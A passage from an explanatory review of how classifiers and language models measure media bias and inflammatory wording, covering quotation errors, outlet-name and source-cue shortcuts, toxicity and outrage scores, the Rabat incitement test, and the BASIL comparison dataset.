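**Names.** An earlier BABE classifier, given only a name, labeled "Donald Trump" biased and "Hillary Clinton" not biased, but its confidence about Trump was only 0.53, close to chance. When Wessel and Horych removed names from the test sentences, macro-F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.79, so names had a small effect.

**Groups.** They built 1,900 sentences from templates, half of them biased, by filling a slot with words for different groups. F1 was 0.91 with left-wing terms and 0.80 with right-wing ones, and 0.75 with female terms and 0.68 with male ones. These scores don't show which kind of error the model made. The lower score for right-wing terms could mean that it misses attacks on the right or that it wrongly flags neutral sentences about the right. Each category also had only a few templates, so one awkward sentence could produce much of a gap.

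The quotation test used 50 biased and 50 neutral statements, each embedded as a quotation in a neutral sentence, such as one that begins "Critics argue that".

| Test sentences | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Biased statement | 82% |
| Neutral statement | 92% |
| Neutral sentence quoting a biased statement | 48% |
| Neutral sentence quoting a neutral statement | 98% |

The model wrongly flagged 52 per cent of the neutral sentences that quoted a biased statement. It flagged 82 per cent of the same statements when they were not quoted, so quotation lowered the rate, but not nearly enough. Wessel and Horych's conclusion that the model fails to recognise the change of context inside quotation marks is therefore slightly too strong.

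### False alarms in an article with many quotations

Suppose an article has 100 sentences, 10 biased and 90 neutral, and none of the neutral ones quotes charged language. At the rates above, the model flags 82 per cent of the biased sentences (8.2) and 8 per cent of the neutral ones (7.2). About half of the 15.4 sentences it flags are therefore biased.

Now suppose 30 of the neutral sentences quote charged statements, as they might in a report on a heated debate:

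| Kind of sentence | Number | Share flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 10 | 82% | 8.2 |
| Neutral, quoting a charged statement | 30 | 52% | 15.6 |
| Other neutral | 60 | 8% | 4.8 |
| All | 100 | | 28.6 |

The model now flags about 29 sentences, of which about 8 are biased (8.2/28.6, or 29 per cent). An article score based on the share of flagged sentences would penalise reporters for covering angry people, because it nearly doubles, from 15 to 29 per cent, although the reporter's own wording is no more biased than before.

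These rates come from template sentences, which are tidier than real news, so the rates on real articles could be better or worse. The 48 per cent figure is based on only 50 sentences and has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Within that margin, the share of flagged sentences that are biased would be 25 to 34 per cent.

### What data augmentation repaired

One way to discourage shortcuts is to add training examples in which they fail. *LLM-based Adversarial Dataset Augmentation for Automatic Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to find words in BABE that indicate a gender, religion, political side or other group, and to suggest replacements from an opposing group. A sentence that mocks a left-wing politician was paired with a copy that mocks a right-wing one, with the same label. Associating either side with bias doesn't help a classifier trained on both. The method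 added 10,986 sentences to the original 3,700 or so.

Wessel then repeated the group test with a RoBERTa model trained on the larger set:

| Words in the template | F1, trained on BABE | F1, with added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Centrist | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Right-wing | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Female | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Male | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Non-binary | 0.69 | 0.54 |

The repair worked for political terms, raising every score and shrinking the gap between left and right from 11 points to 5. For gender, the model ended up performing equally on all three groups, but only slightly better than guessing. Gender still counts as a success by Wessel's main measure, the variance between groups, which fell in four of the six categories tested.

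Some of the copies may have been mislabeled because they kept the original sentence's label. Wessel points out that "She is caring and nurturing" repeats a stereotype, while the same sentence about a man goes against one.

The added sentences do not help a model handle quotations, because swapping group words does not train it to identify who is speaking. Wessel tested only the group templates and acknowledges that the method does not solve the wider problem of context. The method could be extended to quotations by adding neutral sentences that attribute BABE's biased statements to somebody else.

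More training data alone doesn't remove shortcuts either. Horych and colleagues trained a classifier on their large set of model-labelled sentences. It found more of the biased sentences than one trained on human labels, but it also raised more false alarms and was less robust to small changes in the input.

### Source cues in place of political lean

Classifiers of political lean often learn from labels given to whole outlets, so they can succeed by recognising the outlet. *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* (Chun, Choi and Kwon, 2025) tested whether six models do this, using 27,327 articles.

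They began by collecting text that reveals which outlet published an article. The examples have little to do with politics: some Politico articles contained the line "You can unsubscribe at any time", USA Today stories tended to open with a city name, and Fox News often used double dashes.

They then placed one such sentence at the start of articles from outlets with a different lean. A model that judges content should ignore a line about newsletters, but BERT changed its prediction for an average of 62 per cent of the articles and RoBERTa for 57 per cent. These averages exaggerate the typical effect, because they cover only the most effective half of the stock sentences and the most effective 5 per cent of the sentences chosen for their style.

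In another experiment, Chun and colleagues trained each model to predict political lean, then retrained only its last layer to identify the outlet. Depending on the model, it identified the correct outlet for 54 to 78 per cent of the articles. The models had therefore stored information about the outlet, and the insertions show that they used it.

To fix this fault, Chun and colleagues built a model that picks out sentences that help to predict lean but not to identify the outlet. In the more accurate version of the model, the inserted sentences changed only 2 to 18 per cent of predictions on average, depending on the outlet and the kind of cue. This version was less accurate than the earlier models, at 68 per cent compared with about 80 per cent. The loss is hard to interpret because the test also used outlet-level labels, so some of the lost accuracy did not reflect skill at judging articles.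 Measuring how much would require articles that people had labelled individually.

### The outlet's name and language models

Prompted language models can make the same mistake more directly if they see the outlet's name. In *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, Park and Kim (2025) asked six models to label more than 5,700 articles left, centre or right. Each model labelled each article once without a source and again with each of nine outlet names attached, from The Guardian to Breitbart News. Only the name changed, so a consistent shift in the labels must come from the name.

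All six models shifted towards the known lean of the named outlet. On a 0-to-1 scale of shift size, GPT-4.1 scored lowest on the main set of articles, at 0.27, and the others scored between 0.36 and 0.48. Within the Qwen and Llama families, larger models showed more of this bias, so greater ability alone is unlikely to remove it.

Invented outlets had an effect too. Park and Kim combined parts of real outlets' names into new ones, such as "Millennial Times", and the five models they tested shifted in the direction each name suggested. The models were therefore responding to what a name sounds like as well as to what they had learned about real outlets. The most affected articles were those without a strong slant of their own, whose neutrality scores are the most likely to depend on a small difference.

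Park and Kim tried to fix the problem by having GPT-4.1 rewrite the prompt repeatedly until their combined bias score fell. For the Qwen model, it fell from 0.53 to 0.28. One part of the score, the agreement between the shifts and the outlets' lean, fell from 0.61 to 0.09, but the other part, the size of the shifts, fell only from 0.44 to 0.39. Outlet names were therefore still changing Qwen's labels, though no longer in a predictable direction, contrary to Park and Kim's conclusion that the model had become insensitive to them. With the same prompt, Google's Gemma shifted much less (0.18, down from 0.48) but still mostly towards the outlet's lean. Removing the name before scoring is simpler and more reliable, provided that the article itself doesn't mention it.

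Names of speakers are harder to remove, because a political report without them makes little sense. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes an experiment in which language models rated political statements with and without the name of an Austrian party. Adding the name of the Greens or the centre-left SPÖ made the ratings more positive, and adding the name of the centre-right ÖVP or the far-right FPÖ made them more negative. Human coders also use party names as a clue to what a statement means, but the names of the SPÖ and ÖVP had a significant effect only on the models' ratings.

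A source's nationality can also affect scores. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports a test in which four models assessed 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models largely agreed when no source was given. Attributing a statement to a Chinese person lowered the scores from all four, most of all from the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. The statements were not news articles, but an article's score could be biased in the same way when the reporter names the person quoted.

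### Reluctance to give harsh labels

Language models may also be biased toward labels that seem socially acceptable. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) looks for this "social-desirability bias" in three small open models by comparing their labels for tweets with human labels.

Zephyr missed 73 per cent of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3 per cent of the others, while Mistral labelled 60 per cent of the non-hateful tweets as hate speech. All three models labelled too many of the abortion tweets neutral. Human raters had labelled 67.5 per cent of these tweets as opposed to abortion, but the models labelled only 28 to 44 per cent that way. A news classifier with the same fault would score partisan articles as neutral.

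Errors can also cancel out. Zephyr labelled 43 per cent of a set of 500 tweets as hate speech, the same share as the human raters. But it missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the other 285. Checking only the total would not have revealed these errors. The same could happen with a news site's average bias score.

None of the three other prompts Kotte tried fixed the errors across all the models. Asking Mistral to reason first raised its figure for opposition to abortion from 44 to 54 per cent, but a prompt about safety and fairness lowered it to 37 per cent.

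The audit cannot establish that a bias toward acceptable-sounding answers caused these errors. A model may also label a sarcastic tweet "neutral" because it fails to detect the sarcasm. Kotte notes that larger models may behave differently, and the evidence on neutrality comes from 280 tweets about one topic.

*Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found signs of a similar drift in news, with GPT-3.5 labelling left-leaning articles as centrist more often than it did right-leaning ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a left-leaning bias in the model, but they also found that left-leaning articles were longer and tended to reveal their slant late, which may partly explain the result. GPT-3.5 also rated about 70 per cent of its own political texts as centrist, compared with about 15 per cent under the study's other methods. This is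 a reason not to use a model to check the neutrality of news it wrote.

### Restyled texts

A restyling test changes the wording of a text but keeps its claims, so a score for charged wording should change and a score for truthfulness should not.

In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) took ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. They used a language model to replace charged words with milder ones, so that "attack" became "criticism" and a "license to discriminate" became a "permission to discriminate". They showed 176 Republicans a random mix of original and softened versions. They also used six language models to simulate the same readers, giving each simulated reader the age, race and attitudes of a real participant.

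On a seven-point scale of bias against conservatives, the human ratings fell by 0.09 points, which could easily be chance. The simulated readers' ratings fell by 0.24 to 0.44 points, depending on the model. A separate group of Republicans and conservatives who saw both versions side by side did notice a small difference, and their average rating fell from 63 to 59 out of 100.

The models' scores correctly reflect the milder wording, but they are wrong as predictions of how biased readers will find a headline, because the accusation remained and readers evidently responded to that. An editor who softens words until the score improves may leave readers just as distrustful.

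A second experiment used heavier rewriting to adapt the headlines to a conservative style. Conservatives then found them more trustworthy and more complete, but it was no longer clear that the claims stayed the same. One example in the prompt changes a flat statement that nobody is safe from a lawless White House into a report that concerns are growing. Even with the lighter edits, checkers said a factual claim had changed in 24 per cent of their judgements.

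Lost content is a bigger problem in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), which tested judgements of truth. The study rewrote 50 real entertainment articles as harder news and asked four models whether each version was real or fake:

| Model | Originals called fake | Rewrites called fake | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
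| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Rewriting the articles in a sober style did not make any of the models more likely to classify them as believable. DeepSeek's total stayed the same only because three corrections offset three new mistakes. The rewriting kept only about half of the names in the originals, so some verdicts may have changed because details were missing. The study treats the experiment as a diagnostic test, not as proof that style caused the changes.

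*MANTIS* (2026), a project on fake-news detection, uses stricter rewriting instructions that would suit tests of bias scores. A language model rewrites an article in the style of a mainstream newsroom or a popular tabloid. It may reorder the information, but it must preserve the emotional expression of the original and may not add a source, an expert or an evaluative claim. If the model follows these rules, the two versions should get nearly the same objectivity score. A much worse score for the tabloid version would suggest that the scoring program penalises short sentences and forceful openings.

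### Informative cues and newer models

Shortcuts can be valid evidence of slant. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that some source cues may carry real information about political lean, and that their repair removes those too. For example, if only one outlet in a collection calls inheritance tax a "death tax", the phrase identifies the outlet but also takes a side, so a classifier should use it. Charged words, similarly, are often a sign that the writer is judging. These cues fail when they appear without slant, as in a fair article from a partisan outlet or a calm report of a furious speech. A separate score for each article would be most useful in those cases.

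Newer models may also be better at telling a reporter's words from a speaker's. *Does Welsh media need a review?* (2026), a study of the news site Nation.Cymru, first ran the BABE-trained bias-detector on passages that mention a political party. A language model then classified the slant as directed at the party or as the party's criticism of somebody else. The author checked 50 of its answers and agreed with 92 per cent, although reviewing a model's answers tends to produce more agreement than labelling the passages independently. The language model made some mistakes when a passage mentioned several parties, which is common in political news.

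More capable models are also better at detecting slanted wording in general. When Horych and colleagues tested models on BABE, GPT-4 Turbo's average score across different prompts was 0.73 on a correlation measure, while the three small models they chose as labellers averaged 0.42 to 0.55. These figures do not separate quotations from other sentences.

*BAIT* (2026) tested six recent language models on marking passages in news that could trigger a cognitive bias in readers, such as giving too much weight to bad news or to authority. For three kinds of bias with obvious verbal signs, no human annotator had marked any bias in 61 per cent of the passages the models marked. Of the passages the models wrongly marked for negativity, 59 per cent contained a negative word, compared with 20 per cent for random text. In one article, all six models marked a plain report of a death toll and a sentence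 that merely attributed a fact to a public health agency.

The task differs from scoring a writer's objectivity, but the mistakes resemble those of the old word lists, which counted "theft" and "loss" as opinions. The mistakes suggest that newer models can still mislabel unpleasant facts and ordinary attribution as slant. Wessel and Horych published their test sentences, so anyone planning to score news with a newer model can run the quotation test on it first.

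## Measuring inflammatory wording

No standard classifier measures incitement in news, so researchers use programs built for related tasks. Some rate the rudeness of online comments or the outrage in social media posts, and others detect emotions or propaganda techniques. All of them analyse the wording, which is only one element of incitement.

### The Rabat test for incitement

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement. In October 2012, experts convened by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) met in Rabat, Morocco, and agreed on advice for applying this rule. Their Rabat Plan of Action is the appendix to OHCHR's *Informe de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas* (2013). It refers lawmakers to a definition of incitement as statements about national, racial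 or religious groups that "create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence" against their members. Whether a statement meets this definition therefore depends on the risk at the time, which can change from week to week, as it did at the asylum hotel on Mill Lane.

The plan proposes a six-part test for deciding whether a statement is a crime. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how much of each part a text classifier can assess.

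| Part | What a court considers | What the text alone reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The social and political situation at the time | Only what the text mentions |
| Speaker | The speaker's standing with the audience | Perhaps a name or a job title |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite (recklessness is not enough) | Open calls to act, but not hidden aims |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative the speech is, its style and its arguments | Most of it |
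| Extent | The reach and frequency of the speech, and whether the audience could act on it | Almost nothing |
| Likelihood | Whether the speech would probably lead to action against the group, and how soon | Almost nothing |

A user can give a prompted language model some of the missing facts, such as the size of the readership and a list of recent attacks, so that it could take context and speaker into account. But its answer on likelihood would be a forecast, and users would need to compare many such forecasts with later events before trusting them.

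The experts deliberately set a high threshold. OHCHR reports that real incitement often goes unpunished while vague incitement laws are used to persecute minorities. The plan also includes a milder category, speech that deserves no legal penalty but still raises concern about tolerance and civility. Most hostile news writing probably belongs in this category, and a wording score is better suited to finding it than to identifying crimes. Labelling an article "incitement" because of a high score would accuse its writer of a possible offence, although the score measures little more than one of the threshold's six parts.

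### Toxicity scores

The best-known tool borrowed for this purpose is Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to rate online comments. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Many published findings depend on Perspective's scores, so its faults will still affect research after it closes. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions.

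Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. The raters who labelled the training data followed a looser rule, which counted a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to make people leave.

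Neither version mentions danger to a group. The definition concerns whether readers leave, but incitement works by influencing those who stay. The assumption that toxic comments drive people away is also doubtful, since Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there.

The scores run from 0 to 1 but are easy to misread, because Jigsaw normalised them on a collection that was half toxic. If a score is an accurate probability for such a collection, a sentence there with a score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 of being toxic. But if only one news sentence in 100 is toxic, the same score gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8 per cent.

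Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of any input, roughly 80 English words, and the published documentation omits this limit. A researcher who submits a whole article therefore gets a score for only its opening. Splitting the article into pieces avoids this, but the researcher then has to choose between the mean and the maximum of the pieces' scores, and each distorts the result in its own way.

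Perspective appears to perform poorly on text that is closer to political news than blog comments are. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared its scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of incivility. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, since a politely worded smear may be uncivil without being rude.

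Newer tools such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let the user write the definition into the prompt, so a researcher could ask directly about hostility towards groups. This makes them more suitable for news, but their scores depend on who writes the prompt. Wessel and colleagues measured how much changing the definition can change a language model's ratings.

### Moral outrage

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, built a program called the Digital Outrage Classifier. By their definition, a person expresses moral outrage when three conditions hold:

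- The person is responding to a perceived violation of their own morals.
- The feelings include emotions such as anger, disgust or contempt.
- The person blames somebody, holds them responsible or wants to punish them.

This is closer to inflammatory wording than rudeness is, because it includes blame. The training data were 26,000 tweets about five American controversies. Five liberals and five conservatives rated each of the 16,000 tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court nomination hearings. The other tweets covered subjects such as the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane.

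The classifier correctly labelled 75 per cent of the tweets held back from training, with an F1 of 0.71. About 44 per cent of the tweets contained outrage, so a program that always answered "no outrage" would have been right about 56 per cent of the time.

Brady and colleagues also tested whether the classifier measured more than general negativity. Its output correlated at only 0.11 with that of a negative-sentiment classifier, which they take as evidence that the two measure different things. But they had expected every outraged tweet to be negative as well, so the weak correlation may also mean that one of the classifiers made many mistakes.

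News presents outrage differently from tweets. One outraged tweet that Brady and colleagues quote calls a senator a disgrace, in capitals, and tells the senator to shut up. A headline is more likely to report that a decision "sparked fury", which describes other people's anger and not necessarily the writer's. Brady and colleagues warn that the classifier may not work well on other platforms or topics, and they tell researchers to test it on any new kind of text before drawing conclusions. Similarly, programs that detect misinformation do worse on unfamiliar publishers, events and periods, according to the studies collected by Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) in *Yesterday's News*.

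Even an accurate outrage score would not show that readers will act. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes a study in which researchers ran the classifier on over 1.2 million posts linking to 24,785 petitions. Neuroscience News reports that posts with more outrage got more likes and reposts but not more signatures. This shows that the wording people share can differ from the wording that moves them to act. It is only weak evidence about violence, because signing a petition is very different from attacking somebody.

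### Emotion in headlines

Emotion models sort text into categories such as anger and fear, while sentiment models only separate positive from negative. Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022) applied both kinds to 23 million headlines published by 47 popular American outlets from 2000 to 2019. Their paper, *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, is one of the largest studies of news.

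| Emotion label | Change in its share of headlines, 2000 to 2019 |
|---|---|
| Fear | +150% |
| Anger | +104% |
| Sadness | +54% |
| Disgust | +29% |
| Neutral | −30% |

The share of angry headlines roughly doubled. It rose in both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets and was higher on average in right-leaning ones. Some outlets did not exist in 2000, but the trends were similar among the 18 with headlines for every year.

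The emotion model was trained on Twitter and Reddit posts, television dialogue and students' accounts of their own feelings. Rozado and colleagues tested it on 5,353 headlines that online workers had labelled. Its labels matched the workers' for 39 per cent of the headlines, compared with 14 per cent expected from random guessing. The workers agreed with each other only 36 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.16. The model was about as good as a person at this task, but people do it very inconsistently. The sentiment model, which had only two categories, got 75 per cent right.

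Rozado and colleagues accept that the label on any one headline is unreliable, but argue that errors average out over many headlines. To test this, they simulated known trends, added mistakes at the model's measured error rates and tried to recover the trends. They failed with 100 headlines a year, but with 10,000 the method worked well for every emotion except surprise, which they dropped. Their collection has over 300,000 headlines for its smallest year.

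The simulation deals with random error. It leaves open whether the error rates themselves changed between 2000 and 2019, and such a change could create a trend by itself:

measured share = hit rate × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose 5 per cent of headlines are truly angry, and the model recognises 40 per cent of these and wrongly labels 5 per cent of the others as angry. The measured share is 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 6.75 per cent. If the true share doubles to 10 per cent, the measured share rises only to 8.5 per cent. But if the true share stays at 5 per cent and the false-alarm rate rises to 12 per cent, perhaps because the news now covers more crimes and wars, the measured share reaches 13.4 per cent, almost twice the original figure, and averaging millions of headlines would not reveal the mistake.

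Even with constant error rates, a rise may mean that writers are choosing angrier words for the same events, covering more events that make people angry, or quoting angrier politicians. Rozado and colleagues raise the first two as possible explanations for the gap between right-leaning and left-leaning outlets, but do not settle which is correct. They also point out that a negative label applies both to a prime minister who "has been a victim of defamation" and to one who "is selfish", though only the second description is an attack.

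They suggest that the rise may have sharpened after 2010 because Facebook and Twitter had just introduced buttons for liking and retweeting, and news companies had begun testing headlines to see which got the most clicks. They acknowledge that this is speculation, since the data include no measure of either practice.

Researchers can check such models on a sample of their own before using them on news. *Disaster Emotion* describes a study that applied an emotion model trained on social media to disaster coverage. To check the model, two people independently labelled 50 pieces of the coverage, with an alpha of 0.69. They agreed much more than Rozado's raters did, but 50 pieces spread over 11 emotions leave fewer than five for each on average.

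### Loaded language and other propaganda techniques

Detectors of propaganda techniques have a clear advantage over the other tools because they were built for news. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019) introduced a list of 18 techniques and a collection of articles in which annotators marked the passages that use them. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019) describes a competition that used the same list. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) merged rare techniques to leave 14, and a 2023 successor covered 23 techniques and nine languages.

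Three of the techniques are especially relevant to inflammatory wording. Loaded language means words with strong emotional implications, as in "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting". Name calling labels the target as something the audience fears or hates, and exaggeration makes things seem larger or worse than they are. Loaded language can also carry positive emotion, and name calling can also label the target as something the audience loves, so an admiring obituary could score high on both without making readers hostile.

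These lists include only techniques that annotators could judge from the article alone. That makes consistent labels easier to produce, but it excludes most of what the Rabat test covers. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* illustrates loaded language with a headline that begins "Outrage as Donald Trump suggests injecting disinfectant". The word "outrage" is a fair description if many people were outraged, but a reader can't tell that from the headline alone. The example of name calling is a headline that attributes the phrase "Public Enemy Number 1" to the World Health Organization, which was describing a virus. A detector trained on these labels would flag both headlines, though neither is hostile to a vulnerable group.

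### Alarming reports and calm threats

Two invented news items show how a wording score can fail in opposite directions:

> Militiamen murdered 31 villagers on Sunday. Survivors said the gunmen called them "vermin" and burned their homes.

> Spring cleaning starts at the market at nine on Saturday. Our guests will be at prayer until ten.

The first is a sober report, but a toxicity or emotion model will probably score it high because it mentions murder and fire and includes a dehumanising insult. Although the insult is quoted from the gunmen, quotation marks only partly reduce its effect on the score, as Wessel and Horych found with the bias classifier they tested.

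The second looks like a notice about litter, but it could tell readers when and where to drive out a religious minority if a local campaign had spent months calling that minority "our guests" and the plan to expel them "spring cleaning". None of the borrowed tools would detect hostility in the words unless someone had set it up to recognize the code.

Research on toxicity models has found both false positives and false negatives. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective labels replies that oppose hate speech as hateful. They also report that it systematically misses implicit hate, which takes background knowledge to recognize, and detects antisemitism only at a very basic level. Besides adding noise, such errors can reverse rankings, so that an article exposing a hate campaign is scored as more toxic than the campaign's own coded notices.

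A newspaper could lower its score by leaving out the gunmen's insult, which is evidence of why they attacked. Under the Rabat Plan, however, media should report factually and sensitively, in context, while making sure that the public learns about acts of discrimination.

Calmly worded news can also endanger a group through its selection of facts. A newspaper might report every burglary by members of one nationality and hardly any by others. Each article may be accurate and plainly written, and so get a low score for inflammatory wording. The pattern appears only when someone compares the coverage with police records. The Rabat Plan also asks media to avoid unnecessary references to race, religion and similar characteristics. A program can count these references, but whether each one is necessary depends on the story.

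Dialect and identity words also cause false alarms. In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they named an identity. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also disproportionately flags African American English and slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. A reporter who quotes residents in their own dialect could therefore get a worse score than one who paraphrases them in standard English.

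Differences between languages can be just as large. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Using these scores to compare the hostility of Hindi and English newspapers would be meaningless. Hartmann and colleagues add that outsiders cannot trace the causes of such gaps because Jigsaw never documented who labelled the training data.

A program can distinguish a reclaimed slur from an attack if it receives information about the speaker, the target and the preceding conversation. Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to Perspective to accept such information. Coded terms are harder to detect because people replace them once outsiders understand them, so a list from last year may miss the terms in current use.

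### What a text contains and what it does to readers

*BAIT* is a benchmark that tries to label how a passage is likely to affect a reader, whereas propaganda labels record what the text contains. Its codebook describes nine triggers, each a way that wording can exploit a mental shortcut. The trigger for negativity bias requires an article to give harm more weight than the facts support, for example by calling the loss of 200,000 jobs a "catastrophic collapse" and mentioning a gain of 30,000 only in passing. Bad news alone does not count, though language models tested on the benchmark wrongly labeled a plain death toll as a sign of negativity bias.

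The BAIT trigger labels often disagree with labels for persuasion techniques. The 50 BAIT articles came from the 2023 propaganda collection, and 32 of them already had persuasion technique labels. Six of the nine triggers have a close counterpart among the techniques. Kappa was 0.05 to 0.24 for five of these pairs and 0.44 for negativity bias and appeals to fear or prejudice, the pair most relevant to inflammatory wording. Even with that higher agreement, a detector of fear appeals would not reliably show which articles distort a reader's view.

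People also find effects hard to judge. One of BAIT's two annotators found negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11. The benchmark's six language models were given one-line definitions and ten labelled examples. On average, they marked negativity bias in 39 articles, compared with 23 in the final human labels.

The best model came close to human agreement in identifying which triggers an article contains, with an F1 of 0.69 against 0.75 between the annotators. It did much worse at locating the right passages, with an F1 of 0.22 against 0.50. An editor could therefore get a plausible verdict on an article but the wrong sentences as evidence. The annotators had the full codebook, so a more detailed prompt might narrow the gap.

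BAIT's labels are still trained annotators' predictions about a typical reader, so they don't measure how real readers react. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) counted angry reactions to more than a million links on Facebook and looked for outrage in responses to links on Twitter. Links from untrustworthy sources drew more anger on both platforms. Across four sets of Twitter data, the odds that a response contained outrage were 1.35 to 2.66 times as high for these links as for links from more trustworthy sources.

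In an experiment with 730 people, McLoughlin and colleagues also found that headlines chosen to provoke outrage were more likely to be shared, whether true or false. So readers' anger is not a sign that a report is wrong, and a fair article about a corrupt minister should make people angry.

Reactions depend on the event and the audience as well as the wording, so they are a poor measure of wording alone. A cleaner test changes the wording but keeps the facts the same, as Feroz and Kunst tried to do with softened headlines.

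*Moralized language predicts hate speech on social media* comes closer to testing whether certain wording is followed by hostility. The study covered 691,234 tweets by American politicians, television news staff and activists, and about 35.5 million replies. The researchers used a word list to measure the moral language in each tweet and compared it with the amount of hate speech in the replies. The reported link is the kind of evidence that an inflammatory-wording score needs, but it doesn't prove that the moral words caused the hate, because some subjects attract both.

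### Coarse filters and trends

A score with these faults can still save a lot of reading. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 articles, 100 of which contain openly hostile passages. A filter that catches 70 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest will flag 70 hostile articles and 495 others. The researcher then reads 565 articles instead of 10,000, and about one in eight of the flagged articles is hostile.

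The 30 missed articles are the main danger, because they are likely to be the coded or calmly written ones. They are also hard to find by spot checks, since a random sample of 500 unflagged articles would contain only one or two of them. A better check is to ask people who know the local slang and politics to look for examples, then see whether the filter flags them. The filter is suitable for choosing what to read first, but not for certifying that a newspaper is harmless.

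The other reasonable use of these scores is to track trends. Brady and colleagues suggest that changes within one sample may be more accurate than any single estimate from their classifier. In *Monitoring Canada’s Health Care Polycrisis Through News Headline Analysis*, a word list and a trained classifier both rated the sentiment of Canadian health headlines over 58 months. Their monthly averages rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.81, but the classifier gave the lower score in 57 of the months. The two tools would give similar answers about when coverage became more negative but different answers about how negative it was.

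A trend in scores is meaningful only if the tool stays the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49 per cent. Anyone who had scored older articles with the earlier version and newer ones with the later version could have mistaken the effect of the update for a large drop in the toxicity of news.

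A frozen model, which is no longer updated, never learns new slurs and coded terms. Researchers can instead keep every version and rescore the whole collection after each update, but this requires a model they can download and store.

They can also correct a trend for changing error rates by having people label a sample of headlines from the beginning and end of the period. Rearranging the earlier formula gives:

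true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example where measured anger almost doubled, the labels from the final year would show a false-alarm rate of 12 per cent and a hit rate of 40 per cent. The corrected share is (0.134 − 0.12) / (0.40 − 0.12), or 5 per cent, so the apparent rise disappears. The correction works only if the human labels are reliable, and a kappa of 0.16 is far too low. Raters would probably agree more often if they were asked a narrower question than "which emotion is this?", such as whether the headline blames a named group for something.

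## Comparing reports of the same event: what wording does not show

A score computed from one article cannot reflect the facts that the article leaves out. Readers can spot these omissions more easily by comparing several outlets' reports of the same event, because each report contains facts that the others could have included.

Here are two invented reports on the first year of a street without cars:

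> Paper A: The council closed Bridge Street to cars a year ago. Shop takings there have since fallen by 8 per cent, and three shops have shut. "My customers can't park," said Ann Hale, who sells shoes.

> Paper B: The council closed Bridge Street to cars a year ago. Road injuries there have since fallen from 14 a year to five, and five shops have opened. "My children walk to school now," said Tom Reed, who lives nearby.

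Even if every statement is true, readers of paper A will probably think the closure is failing, while readers of paper B will probably think it is succeeding. Neither reporter uses judgmental words, so a program that rates wording should give both reports a near-perfect score. A reader would need both papers to learn that more shops have opened than shut.

### BASIL: 100 events, three reports of each

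BASIL, the collection on which Fahs and colleagues tested their classifiers, uses this design. According to *In Plain Sight*, the collection's 300 articles form 100 sets of three, ten for each year from 2010 to 2019. Each set contains one article from Fox News, one from the New York Times and one from the Huffington Post, all about the same event in American politics. BASIL's creators chose 16 sets by hand. For the others, a program proposed articles with similar headlines and openings published within three days of each other, and an annotator made the final choice.

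Two annotators read each set without knowing which outlets had published the reports. They marked every passage that tended to change a reader's feelings about a main person or group in the story, then discussed and resolved their disagreements. They labelled each passage as lexical bias, which a reporter can usually fix by rephrasing, or as informational bias, which includes tangential and speculative details.

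| Marked passages | New York Times | Fox News | Huffington Post | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational bias | 468 | 421 | 360 | 1,249 |
| Lexical bias | 168 | 152 | 158 | 478 |
| Total | 636 | 573 | 518 | 1,727 |
| Share inside quotations | 32% | 52% | 42% | 42% |

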